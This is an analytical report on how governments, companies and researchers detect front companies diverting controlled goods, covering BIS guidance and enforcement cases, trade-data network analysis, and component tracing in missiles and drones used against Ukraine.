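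Another addition concerns distributors that order chipmaking machines. Manufacturers usually customize these machines for a particular factory or install them there, so a distributor without a factory can't be the end user, and BIS wants the supplier to find out who is. Later additions cover cloud services (January 2025) and part-ownership by listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the ownership rules suspended until 10 January 2027.

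*Know Your Customer Resources*, by three BIS officials, Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, lists warning signs specific to freight forwarders. One is payment from a company that has no apparent connection to the deal and is in a different country from the destination. The pump order, in which a broker in one country pays for equipment bound for a glass plant in another, fits this description, but so does a good deal of legitimate trade through agents.

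Procurement agents can read this list too, so the most useful red flags are hard to avoid. An agent can learn to describe a pump's performance and can pay by bank transfer instead of cash. It is much harder to produce a working glass plant with a suitable space for the pump and an engineer there to meet the technician.

### Leads from governments

A seller can't see intelligence reports or other companies' sales, so governments pass on some leads. BIS describes several ways of doing this, which impose different duties on sellers.

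A supplier-list letter names foreign companies that BIS suspects of diversion but has not publicly listed. BIS may send one to a firm that has never dealt with any of those companies. In March 2024 it began sending lists of companies that, according to commercial trade data, had diverted high-priority goods to Russia. The recipient has to check any order from a company named in the letter closely for red flags.

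In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a firm to watch for a particular customer or for inquiries about a particular item. If either appears, BIS asks the firm to refuse the order, or at least suspend it, and call the local enforcement office. This is one of the few methods that can detect a network when it e-mails a price inquiry, before it has bought anything.

In a "red flag" letter, BIS tells a firm that one of its customers may have illegally sent on the same type of item the firm previously sold it. The firm then needs positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and BIS advises it to keep detailed records of how it reached that conclusion. Without that evidence, the firm should refuse the order or apply for a license. An "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement for specified goods, customers or destinations. The recipient breaks the law if it ships without a license,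 whatever it believes about the buyer.

The letters make it hard for a firm to claim later that it didn't know. BIS treats a firm's decision to ignore a red flag BIS pointed out as an aggravating factor. Firms that help with a Project Guardian request can expect credit for it in a later case, even an unrelated one. But letters, like designations, name companies, so a customer can order through a new company or from a competing supplier that received no letter.

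Lists of high-priority goods can help a seller spot a suspicious order even when the buyer has changed its name. BIS, the EU, Japan and Britain drew up the Common High Priority List, which in July 2024 had 50 items that Russia seeks for its weapons programs. The list uses six-digit customs codes, which exporters already put on their shipping papers. Each code covers a whole category of goods, so many harmless sales also match. BIS encourages sellers of these goods to check customers against the website of the Trade Integrity Project, run by the UK-based Open-Source Centre, which lists companies that have shipped these items to Russia since 2023. The site relies on trade records, so it won't include a company set up last month.

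### Visiting the buyer

Licensing officers, unlike most sellers, can ask for an end-use check, in which an official visits the foreign buyer. In a pre-license check, the official visits before the goods leave to find out whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, the official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

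According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or more than 500 for each pre-license check. The other 1,786 checks came after delivery, when officials could discover diversion but not prevent that shipment. According to a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, there were only 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025. BIS says such officers did about 88 percent of the checks, which works out to roughly 150 each.

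In fiscal year 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) selected only 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, or about one in ten thousand, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Most of those exports were probably harmless, so the figure understates how closely BIS watches risky goods. The audit doesn't count risky shipments separately, though, so we can't tell what share of them BIS checks.

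The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications selected for China and Hong Kong over five years were still open in BIS's records. Officers had not carried out 23 of them, and staff had not closed the other 76 on time. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not added buyers with bad results to the internal watch list, which would have brought extra scrutiny to their next orders. BIS managers, who learned of the backlog from the auditors, accepted the recommendations and added the missing names or opened investigations.

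BIS makes few visits, so it has to choose them well. Its analysts select cases from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes analysts searching millions of records by hand using spreadsheets. One analyst looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the agency's guide to choosing high-risk shipments.

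In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, officers carried out 676 on-site checks that mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. An unverified rating means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company was not at its address or refused entry. The company may be a shell, or it may just have moved. Almost a fifth of the checks failed to confirm a legitimate buyer, but analysts had picked these buyers because they looked risky, so this figure doesn't show how much trade overall is illicit.

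A favorable result has limits too. BIS staff notify foreign governments, companies or both before a visit, which may give a dishonest buyer time to prepare or even stage equipment. An official who sees a pump in a glass plant also can't tell whether it will still be there in a month.

### Sellers who had reason to know

TE Connectivity had the compliance staff that a small distributor lacks, but it still sold to buyers on the Entity List. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle allegations of 79 violations. BIS (2024) said the company had sent $1.74 million of unlisted goods, including wires, circuit-board connectors and pressure scanners, to Chinese missile, drone and military electronics organizations. Huneke discussed the settlement in Bloomberg Law as a warning to firms that sell ordinary-looking parts.

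The BIS charging letter describes how the checks allegedly failed. A sales director in China told his staff to refer to certain military customers by number so that US compliance staff would not see their names. Salespeople gave distributors the names and stated uses of customers the company had already approved, and the distributors put these on end-use certificates. They did the same for some harmless orders to get them approved faster, so a false certificate didn't always mean a forbidden buyer.

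In another part of the company, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly hid sales to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a listed body that does research on hypersonic missiles. The distributor called the center "Mianyang" in its paperwork and held meetings in nearby hotels instead of at the site. The two American employees who managed these sales could not read Chinese, but the center's name appeared in reports that distributors had sent to the sales staff. The employees who screened orders checked only each order's certificate. The company's screening also missed a listed university because the distributor had spelled the university's name slightly differently from the four versions on the Entity List.

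Both schemes were exposed by reports from inside the company, not by questioning customers. The first emerged in October 2017 through the company's internal reporting system. The second emerged two years later, when the distributor accidentally left revealing information in an e-mail and then asked two sales employees to help hide it. One of them reported it instead. TE investigated and disclosed the sales to BIS, which reduced the penalty. The maximum penalty for the 79 violations was about $29 million.

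Larger recent penalties also concern sellers with unusually good information about the buyer. BIS's *News and Updates* reports that the software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million. Cadence admitted selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that used an alias, when it had reason to know that its equipment was on the university's campus. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over shipments through South Korea to a Chinese customer. The company was already selling to that customer when BIS added the customer to the Entity List.

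These cases are good evidence that the knowledge standard can be used to punish firms that ignore what their own staff know, but weaker evidence that firms can recognize a competent front company. The enforcement record leaves out many of the method's successes, because when a seller notices a red flag and refuses the order, there is usually no violation for BIS to announce. It also leaves out sales to front companies that nobody noticed.

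The threat of a penalty has probably become more serious. BIS reports that administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, though one case, Cadence, accounts for $95 million of that. Most sellers are weighing a certain profit against an unlikely penalty. The person asked to investigate the customer may also earn a commission on the sale, and a distributor with five employees may have nobody else to do it. BIS offers free advice, and answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, but sellers have to suspect a problem before they call.

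A well-prepared front company can also pass the ordinary checks. Huneke cites press reports of chip smugglers who set up a fake company with its own website and e-mail domain. In the pump order, the broker could name a real glass plant and give a plausible reason for wanting the pump. The seller would then have no red flag to resolve and could legally rely on the broker's statements.

Suppose instead that the broker prepares badly, and three of the four sales offices he e-mails turn him down. The BIS guidance lets a seller who suspects a buyer decline the order without telling anyone. Unless one of the three reports the inquiry, the fourth office won't know about the refusals.

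## Can unknown front companies be found in trade and company records?

If a sales office accepts a broker's order, the shipment goes through customs, and in some countries anyone can buy the customs record. In *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data*, Godsey and Lincy describe Datamyne, a vendor that sells trade data on more than 50 countries. For some of these countries, the data include records of individual shipments that name the companies involved, taken from customs agencies and bills of lading.

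With these records, an analyst can see which companies buy from the same supplier, which the suppliers themselves can't. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports on a two-year pilot project by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates security threats with public data, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. Searching for controlled goods by customs code did little to reveal new front companies because the codes are too broad, and the pilot's analysts mostly searched by trading partner instead.

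### Working outward from known buyers

The analysts started with companies already identified as procurers. They looked up every foreign company that had sold to one, and then every other company in the buyers' country that had bought from those sellers. For example, if a trading company in Islamabad is a known procurer and buys pressure gauges from a dealer in Hong Kong, the dealer's other Pakistani customers become leads. They may have nothing in common with the trading company except a need for gauges, so an analyst still has to check each one's purchases, address, owners and website.

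This method needs a list to start from, and there was a fairly good one for Pakistan. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions*, the US Commerce Department listed nearly 100 entities after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test, most of them state-controlled. From 2014 it also targeted the private trading companies that bought for them. These companies are a better starting point for finding other front companies because they do the same job.

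*Trick of the Trade* (Margolin and Bukharin, 2020) describes how C4ADS analysts took the names of 55 entities in Pakistan from the US Entity List and a similar Japanese list, then traced their trade in more than four million records. The 55 had bought from 955 foreign suppliers. When the analysts added the other buyers in Pakistan that had used those suppliers, they had 3,080 companies linked by 35,872 shipments.

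Arterburn and colleagues later called the 3,080 companies new entities of concern in Pakistan, but the figure in *Trick of the Trade* counts both Pakistani and foreign companies. It seems to include the 955 suppliers and the 55 known entities, which would leave about 2,070 other Pakistani buyers. Most of them had probably just bought something from a popular supplier.

To narrow the search, the analysts picked out 33 suppliers that had sold to at least two known entities. About a third were in mainland China, and another third were in the transshipment hubs of Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The analysts then examined the suppliers' other Pakistani customers. Based on the customers' goods, addresses and corporate connections, they judged 46 to be at high risk of buying for the nuclear program, though another team might have chosen a somewhat different group.

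Sunton Tech, an electronics seller in Hong Kong, was one of the 33 suppliers. No government had listed it when Margolin and Bukharin wrote. In 2016 and 2017 it sent at least 60 shipments to Integrated Solutions, an alias of a listed organization that procures for Pakistan's missile and drone programs. It also supplied at least six other listed companies and two of the 46.

In a blog post previewing *Trick of the Trade*, Margolin and Bukharin (2020) describe their investigation of Kepler Corporation, a buyer in Islamabad. In January 2019 Kepler imported six valves described as "nuclear safety class 2", at about $2,650 each, from a company in Hong Kong. Over about three years, that company's only other Pakistani customers were a nuclear power station and a probable front company for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. Seventy percent of Kepler's foreign suppliers had also sold to known procurers.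 Two companies already linked to the nuclear program had used Kepler's address.

The valve seller is better evidence than the 70 percent figure. A dealer with only three customers in a country, one a nuclear plant and another a probable front company, is unusual, while a big manufacturer may sell to listed companies as well as everyone else. Margolin and Bukharin don't say what share would be normal for a Pakistani importer of similar goods. The valves could also have been for the nuclear plant, which is civilian, although it is on the Entity List.

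The search only finds buyers that share a supplier with a known entity. A network could avoid detection by giving each front company its own supplier, but it would need many more willing suppliers. Goods smuggled past customs don't appear in the records. Margolin and Bukharin add that C4ADS was looking for new companies in known weapons programs, and that an unknown program would probably be much harder to detect.

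India has few listed procurers, so C4ADS started with more than 40,000 public records of tenders, in which state facilities invite companies to bid for contracts. It found 222 companies that had worked for seven nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. This trade was not necessarily illicit, and it was easier to find because the facilities had published their contractors' names.

### Deciding when two names are one company

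These searches depend on recognizing a company whenever it appears in the records, but clerks misspell names, abbreviate them and transliterate them between alphabets. Deciding which records refer to the same company is called entity resolution. Analysts who miss half of a known entity's shipments may also miss some of its suppliers, and then the other customers of those suppliers.

Levenshtein distance, a simple tool for matching company names, is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. Garcia (2022), in *Trade Secrets*, used it at C4ADS to look for exports by companies in China Poly Group, a state-owned conglomerate with a defense business. Turning "POLY TECHNOLOGY" into "POLY TECHNOLOGIES", for example, takes three changes. Garcia divided the number of changes by the length of the name in the trade record. Here that name was "POLY TECHNOLOGY", which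 has 15 characters including the space, so the result was 20 percent. Garcia treated pairs below 33 percent as possible matches.

Dividing by name length matters because a one-letter difference is more significant in a short name than in a long one. An unrelated company, SCHUCO POLYMER TECHNOLOGIES, fails the test because more than a third of its characters would have to change. The search produced 150 possible names, which the analysts checked by hand. For ambiguous ones, such as "P Aviation Tech Inc", they compared the address in the trade record with the registered address of the Poly company.

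Any similarity cutoff for matching company names will get some wrong. In *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021) matched Dutch companies by comparing three-letter fragments of their names. They set the cutoff at 90 percent after looking at examples. Vistra Management Services and Vita Management Services were 80 percent similar but different companies, while two Sempter Fidelis companies were 92 percent similar and belonged to the same group.

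Hisano, Sornette and Mizuno (2019), in *Prediction of ESG Compliance using a Heterogeneous Information Network*, merged two company records only if the names were similar and the website, map coordinates or stock symbol matched exactly. When they inspected the results, they found that this rule made few false matches but missed many true ones, because some records had none of the three identifiers. Front companies have no stock symbol and may have no website, so the rule would often miss matches between their records.

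Comparing the spelling of names can't connect the alias Integrated Solutions with its owner, Advanced Engineering Research Organization. It also wouldn't have helped TE Connectivity's screeners when a distributor called a listed Chinese research center "Mianyang". Language models may be better at matching abbreviations and translated names, but they would also need other information to connect an alias with its owner.

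The C4ADS and NTI pilot applied machine learning to the other information in each record. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a record by a series of simple questions, such as whether the supplier is in Hong Kong. Such a model normally needs examples of both kinds of record it has to tell apart, but the analysts only had examples of one kind, shipments by known entities. Most of the other, unlabeled records were innocent, but some belonged to known entities under garbled names, and others to procurers nobody had identified. The analysts therefore used positive-unlabeled learning, which doesn't treat every unlabeled record as innocent.

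The model matched up to twice as many shipments to known entities as before, because it also used features such as addresses, goods and trading partners. In one weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46. After about an hour of review, analysts decided two were false positives and several others were shipments by known entities that manual screening had missed. That is a very good error rate, but the model only had to recognize companies on the list, and Arterburn and colleagues say it performs poorly at finding new ones.

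### Shared directors and addresses

Poly Group consists of more than 2,900 companies, too many for a full list to be much use as a list of suspects. BIS had put one of them, Poly Technologies, on the Entity List in 2014. Garcia searched Chinese company records for companies that Poly Technologies owned or that shared current or former officers with it.

One result was Surpass Commercial, another subsidiary of Poly Group. Surpass and Poly Technologies own no shares in each other, but a former director of Surpass was chairman of Poly Technologies, and Surpass's chairman headed two of Poly Technologies' subsidiaries. Surpass had made 11 shipments of dual-use goods to Kazan Giproniiaviaprom, a Russian defense company that had also bought from Poly Technologies.

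In all, Garcia reports 281 previously unreported shipments from Poly Group companies to Russian defense organizations between 2014 and 2022. Poly Technologies sent 268 of them to the missile maker Almaz Antey. One shipment in January 2022 contained antenna parts labeled with the name of the radar used in Russia's S-400 anti-aircraft system. Because Poly Technologies shipped under its own name and described the goods accurately enough to identify the radar, its shipments are weak evidence that the method can expose a company trying to hide. Surpass was closer to a hidden supplier, but it was a subsidiary of the same state group.

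UN investigators had used shared addresses and board members in the same way, by hand. Hisano and colleagues retell a case that began in 2008, when Japanese police exposed a firm trying to export luxury goods to North Korea. One of the ships the firm managed belonged to a company in a tax haven. That company's contact details led to another company with the same registered address as the firm. An investigator then found that two other companies connected to the firm's business partner shared a board member.

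Companies can also share directors and addresses for innocent reasons. Corporate service providers set up and run companies for clients, and may supply both a director and an address. They need a license in the Netherlands, and Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues wanted to estimate how many operate without one. They linked 1.9 million Dutch companies to their directors, addresses and owners, and analyzed the 36,543 directors with at least three positions. They calculated 48 features for each director, such as the share of companies with foreign owners and the number of companies at the most common address. They then looked for directors with features similar to those of 909 directors they had identified as licensed providers.

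The algorithm flagged 2,944 unlicensed directors. The researchers examined a random sample of 100 and judged 11 to be at high risk of providing illegal services. After a second algorithm found a few that the first had missed, they estimated that there were about 400 illegal providers among some 35,600 unlicensed directors, or about 1 in 90. A flagged director was therefore about ten times as likely as the average unlicensed director to be an illegal provider, but most of those sampled were not judged to be one.

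The 11 percent figure depends on the researchers' judgment, and they note that it isn't a regulatory or judicial finding. Their check was not fully independent because it relied partly on the address and ownership data that the algorithm had used. They left out directors with only one or two companies because public data makes it extremely difficult to tell a small provider from a freelancer. A front company's director may well have no other companies, in which case he would have been left out too.

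The average director working for a licensed provider managed about 20 companies, so two companies with the same professional director may have no other connection. A shared address is weak evidence of a link if hundreds of companies use it, and stronger evidence if it is a small office that three companies use. Margolin and Bukharin found Kepler's neighbors by converting addresses to map coordinates, which removes differences in how clerks write them. But coordinates may identify only a building, and Kepler had office 13 on the second floor of an arcade. The match would be weaker if the other companies only rented rooms nearby.

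A link is more convincing when unrelated companies seldom have it. Pegasus General Trading, in the United Arab Emirates, had sent more than 90 shipments to a Pakistani engineering company called NESTACC. Margolin and Bukharin found that an organization in Pakistan named NESTACC had registered Pegasus's website. Together, the registration and the shipments suggest a closer relationship than that of buyer and seller, although one company may register a website for another as a favor.

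### Looking for unusual shipments

The pilot's other model was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each record into a short code and reconstruct the record from it. It reconstructs records poorly when they are unlike those in its training data. The analysts trained it on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to the country's weapons program. They then ran it on every shipment and investigated those with large reconstruction errors like those for known procurers' shipments.

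The model produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of trade data, and the US government later listed at least four of the companies. One lead was a company about half an hour from an enrichment site. It had imported lathes, valves, ball bearings and measuring devices, but Arterburn and colleagues could find nothing about its business online or in company registries. Manual analysis had missed it because it had no recorded trade with companies previously linked to weapons programs. The US Commerce Department later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

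However, an unusual shipment isn't necessarily suspicious, since a factory that imports one odd machine may also produce a large error. Shipments by unidentified procurers are also in the training data as normal trade, and if there are many of them, the model may learn to reconstruct them too.

Some methods look only for unusual prices. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, searched 100,000 records from Comtrade, the UN trade database, for signs of chemical smuggling. He compared prices per kilogram within each customs code and found 1,351 records with prices far outside the usual range. After excluding records of less than a kilogram, he marked 1,288 for customs review.

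Bin Ramli supports the method by noting that it detected a surge of very large trades in early 2021, when a new US law was changing the market. But lawful traders also change their purchases when rules change, so the surge is weak evidence that the flagged records involve smuggling. Comtrade also publishes totals for trade between countries, without company names. Customs can use an odd price there to decide which route and product to examine, but not to identify the company.

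### Why a later listing is weak proof

The pilot's main evidence that its methods work is that at least ten of the companies it had identified were added to the US Entity List during the research. The search through suppliers had found six of them and the autoencoder four. This gives the methods some support, since BIS has license files and intelligence that C4ADS doesn't, and very few importers are ever listed.

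But BIS may have heard about some of the companies from C4ADS. Deccan Herald's *India, Pakistan nuclear procurement networks larger than thought, study shows* says that past C4ADS reports had often led to law enforcement action. Garcia also writes that C4ADS's methods had supported more than ten US and international law enforcement actions in a year. A listing that starts with a C4ADS tip doesn't independently confirm it. The Pakistan search also started partly from BIS's own list, so it was likely to find companies similar to those BIS had already listed.

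The listings also don't show how many leads were wrong, because the unlisted ones may be innocent or BIS may not have investigated them yet. BIS had listed 13 percent of the 46, if all six companies were among them, and 8 percent of the autoencoder's 50 leads. Arterburn and colleagues don't report how many other Pakistani procurers BIS listed in the same period, so we can't tell how many the methods missed.

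The Poly Group case is even weaker confirmation. C4ADS's *US Sanctions Poly Technologies for Enabling War in Ukraine* links new US sanctions in June 2024 to the organization's earlier reports on the company. But the State Department had first sanctioned Poly Technologies in 2013, so the later sanctions don't show that C4ADS had found an unknown supplier.

A better test would be to leave ten of the 55 known entities out of the starting list and count how many the search finds. To estimate false positives, investigators could check a random sample of leads against evidence the search didn't use. This is difficult for trade data because governments don't publish export licenses, and Margolin and Bukharin say that without them it is rarely possible to establish that a transaction was illegal.

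### Finding 100 buyers in a million

The hypothetical test from the earlier screening example, which catches 90 percent of illicit cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones, does no better on a whole country's trade. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 buyers are front companies. The test would flag 90 of them and 9,999 innocent buyers, so only about 0.9 percent of its 10,089 flags would be correct.

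The odds give the same result. Before the test, the odds that a buyer is a front company are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. The test is 90 times as likely to flag a given front company as a given innocent buyer, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 111.

Suppose the analysts apply a second test, with the same error rates, to the 10,089 flagged buyers. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the 90 front companies and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent buyers, so about 45 percent of the remaining flags are correct. But the two tests together miss 19 front companies, while the first test alone missed 10.

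Independent tests are hard to find, though. A company might fail the first test because it buys from a supplier that also sells to listed companies, and the second because it buys the same kinds of goods as they do. An honest pump maker could easily fail both, since the supplier sells those goods. If the second test wrongly flags 20 percent of the innocent buyers that failed the first, about 2,000 innocent buyers are still flagged, and only about 4 percent of the flags are correct. A company's address or website registration is a better second test because it is less closely related to what the company buys.

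Another solution is to work outward from known entities, which narrows the search to a group with a higher proportion of front companies. If the shared suppliers have 2,000 customers and 50 are front companies, the same first test would catch 45 of them and flag about 20 innocent buyers, so around 70 percent of the flags would be right. But the analysts would miss any front company outside the 2,000.

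A high proportion of true cases can also make a method look better than it is. Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms (2022), in *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention*, looked for exporters who avoided EU duties on unfairly cheap goods by sending them through third countries. Without using company names, they added up each product's trade between the exporting country, every possible third country and the EU, and looked for a rise while the duty applied.

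The model identified 86 percent of the trade flows that the EU had investigated. But the EU had investigated 14 of the 18 flows in the data, so a rule that flagged all 18 would have caught every investigated flow and been right 78 percent of the time. An investigation also doesn't prove that anyone avoided the duty.

### When governments close the records

China restricts foreign data vendors' access to its export records, and the available records omit the foreign customer's name. Garcia instead used other countries' records of imports from China and of Chinese goods passing through them, which analysts call mirror data. A Chinese export to Russia that is missing from the Chinese data can still appear in Russia's import records. C4ADS combined more than 500 million trade records for this purpose. The combined data are incomplete, and their accuracy varies with each country's reporting standards.

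Mirror data are useful only if the importing country's records are available. Garcia lists the United States, Russia and India among the large economies that still published such records in 2022. Arterburn and colleagues warned a year earlier that governments might restrict access, make the records harder to collect in bulk or remove details from them. They suggest combining trade data with company registries, satellite images and ship positions.

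Some Russian records from 2024 and 2025 were still available. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, examined shipments from those years worth more than $10,000 and found over 6,000 foreign companies that had supplied sanctioned Russian firms, the defense sector or its business partners. It used the first step of the outward search, from known buyers to their suppliers. The outlet calls its list incomplete because the data were fragmentary. If Russia fully closed its import records, no public record would name both companies in a direct sale from China, and Comtrade's totals could not replace that information.

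## What do the foreign parts in captured weapons reveal about who bought them?

Even when a government closes its customs records, the weapons it fires contain evidence of its imports. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organization that documents weapons diverted to war zones, uses this evidence to try to trace the buyer. Analysts who use trade data know the company but have to guess what its purchases were for, whereas CAR starts with a part found inside a missile or drone and has to identify the company.

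### From the wreckage to the first buyer

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) photograph a weapon and its parts, record the date and place, copy the markings and interview the forces that hold the remains. According to CAR's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024), they don't base investigations on pictures from social media, because the source of those pictures is often hard to verify.

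Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has recorded well over 12,000 components there from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. The figure comes from *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (CAR and Hayes, 2025), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research center. CAR wrote the half about fieldwork, and David Hayes, an export-control consultant, wrote the half about policy. The components are not a random sample, because CAR gets access to only some of the weapons that Ukraine recovers and can examine only the parts that survive the impact.

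A chip is usually marked with a brand and model number, and often a batch or date code. The brand doesn't show where the chip was made, because many chip companies design their products and pay factories in other countries to make them. Some chips are also counterfeit, as CAR has confirmed with the companies whose names were on them.

CAR then sends the manufacturer a trace request asking who bought the part, with photographs, markings and details of where it was found. WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing* reports how CAR's Damien Spleeters explained the procedure to a US export-control advisory committee. The manufacturer has 28 days to answer. CAR summarizes the answer in writing, and the manufacturer has another 28 days to correct the summary. The first buyer is usually a distributor, so CAR asks the distributor for its customer, and continues until someone doesn't reply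 or has no record.

Mass-produced components rarely have individual serial numbers, so a manufacturer can often say which customers received a batch, but not which of them received a particular chip.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests from 2015 to 2019 and received 1,238 replies, according to its report *A Case For Tracing*. Most replies gave CAR enough information to continue, but only about a quarter of those led to a request further along the chain, or at most one for every ten requests sent. In 30 percent of attempted traces, the records had been destroyed or CAR couldn't obtain them, for example because the company no longer existed. However, most of the weapons CAR was able to date during that period were more than 20 years old, and makers of recent chips are more likely to have kept their sales records.

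### What a date code proves

In mid-August 2026 Ukraine shot down a Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered attack drone. One of its diodes was marked with the brand of the US company Vishay and the date code 2607, for the seventh week of 2026. The code appears in a Ukrainian intelligence report described in the Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). If the code is genuine, the diode went from the factory to the drone in six months at most, so it can't have come from a stockpile that Russia built up before the invasion.

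In the first year of the war in Ukraine, investigators could not rule out that the foreign parts in Russian weapons came from prewar stockpiles. In March 2023, Conflict Armament Research first found Russian weapons containing parts made after the invasion.

A date code gives the earliest date a chip could have been bought, but the actual purchase may be much later because distributors can keep chips in stock for years. A chip from 2019 in a missile built in 2024 could come from stock that Russia bought legally before the war, or from an order that a front company placed a few months before assembly. A recent code also doesn't show that the manufacturer broke the law. If the part needs no license, the manufacturer may legally sell it to a distributor in Hong Kong, and any offense happens later.

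A forger can print any date code on a counterfeit part. The same Geran-4 contained a transistor marked with the Infineon brand and a date of June 2025. Infineon, a German chipmaker, said the transistor was most likely counterfeit, according to The Insider's *В российских беспилотниках и ракетах, атакующих Украину, нашли новые европейские комплектующие* (2026). That may be true, but it is also a convenient answer for the company, and outsiders don't have the production records to check it.

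Many parts have no readable date. The Geran-4 contained nearly 100 foreign components, and only 12 had one. Seven of those were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. Even one recent date is enough to show that a weapon was assembled recently, because it must have been built after that part was made.

The recovery date gives the other limit on when a part was bought. In April 2023 CAR examined an Iranian Shahed drone that Ukraine had recovered on the 22nd. It contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January. Within about 14 weeks, the converter had been sold, shipped to Iran and built into a drone, which Russia had then received and launched. That left little time for the converter to sit in stock, which suggests a regular supply channel.

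Date codes can also show that a country is replacing imported parts, but less reliably. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, 29 percent of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those dated 2023 and 94 percent of those dated 2024. CAR and Hayes present these figures as a way to assess the effect of sanctions. But Russian parts can reach a Russian factory within weeks, while smuggled ones may take months. The newest parts in a missile would therefore be mostly Russian even if the factory had not changed its suppliers, so some of the increase may be due to delivery times.

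### The missile that hit Kharkiv

On 2 January 2024, Russia fired a ballistic missile at Kharkiv, Ukraine. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) first had to establish who had built it. CAR's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) explains how they ruled out the similar Russian Iskander. The missile's tail was about 110 centimeters across, compared with 95 for the Iskander, and its steering actuators differed in size and shape. The ring of 20 bolts around the igniter matched an official photograph from a North Korean factory, and a barometer bore a handwritten Korean character. The investigators concluded that the missile was North Korean, probably a KN-23 or KN-24.

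CAR examined the missile's electronics, mostly from the navigation system, and found more than 290 foreign components of 50 different models. Companies based in the United States accounted for 75 percent of them, European companies for 16 percent and Asian companies for 9 percent. CAR could read date codes on only half of the components. More than three quarters of those codes, roughly 110, indicated manufacture between 2021 and 2023. From the newest codes, CAR concluded that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. By then, UN sanctions had prohibited North Korea's missile program for almost 17 years.

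The missile also had the number 112 stamped on several parts. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) thought this might refer to the February 11 plant, where North Korea reportedly assembles these missiles, or to 2023, which is year 112 in the North Korean calendar. CAR's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) reports that on 3 September 2024 investigators documented the number 113 on two actuators from a missile used on 18 August. Because the number rose by one from one year to the next, it is probably a date, and CAR now reads 113 as 2024. The marking was the first public evidence that Russia was firing North Korean missiles made that year.

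CAR's director, Jonah Leff, presented the Kharkiv findings to the UN Security Council in June 2024, according to JURIST's *Weapons expert presents evidence to UN Security Council*. The UN panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea had lost its mandate two months earlier. Trade records could hardly have supported the same case, because they might show a Chinese company buying American chips but not that the chips were in a North Korean missile.

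CAR and Hayes found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had supplied North Korea directly or known about the military use, so the 75 percent figure does not measure how much American companies sold to the country. US brands accounted for a smaller share, 48 percent, of the components in CAR's larger sample of Iranian drones and North Korean missiles.

A specialized part is more useful to an investigator than a common chip. Katsu Furukawa, a former member of the UN panel, said that most of the parts in CAR's photograph of the Kharkiv components looked like ordinary commercial items, according to Arab News. In the panel's investigations, a few specific items, such as pressure transmitters and flight control computers, had usually led to the buyers. Few vendors sell such items, so each sale is easier to find.

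### Where the trail ends

In three North Korean missiles that Russia used in 2024, CAR found two components from the same European manufacturer, which agreed to help trace them. The manufacturer had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong in several consignments. One left in December 2017 and another in April 2021, each about a month after manufacture. CAR then identified three Chinese wholesalers as the reported end users.

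Wholesalers buy goods to resell them, so a wholesaler is an odd end user, and someone in the supply chain could have questioned the sale. One of the three companies had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il had reportedly visited the company. Another was a customer for components in both the March and the September missiles. These are good reasons to investigate both companies, but CAR describes them only as the last known custodians. A large wholesaler might have sold the parts to a shop or a broker without knowing where they were going.

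An Austrian motion sensor was found in a Russian Geran-2 drone that failed to explode. According to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*, its maker, ams-OSRAM, delivered it to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024. It then went to a company in China that ams-OSRAM considered the end user. The contract prohibited military use. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's envoy for sanctions, says that parts typically pass through three or four intermediaries on the way to Russia, but ams-OSRAM knew of only two companies in this case.

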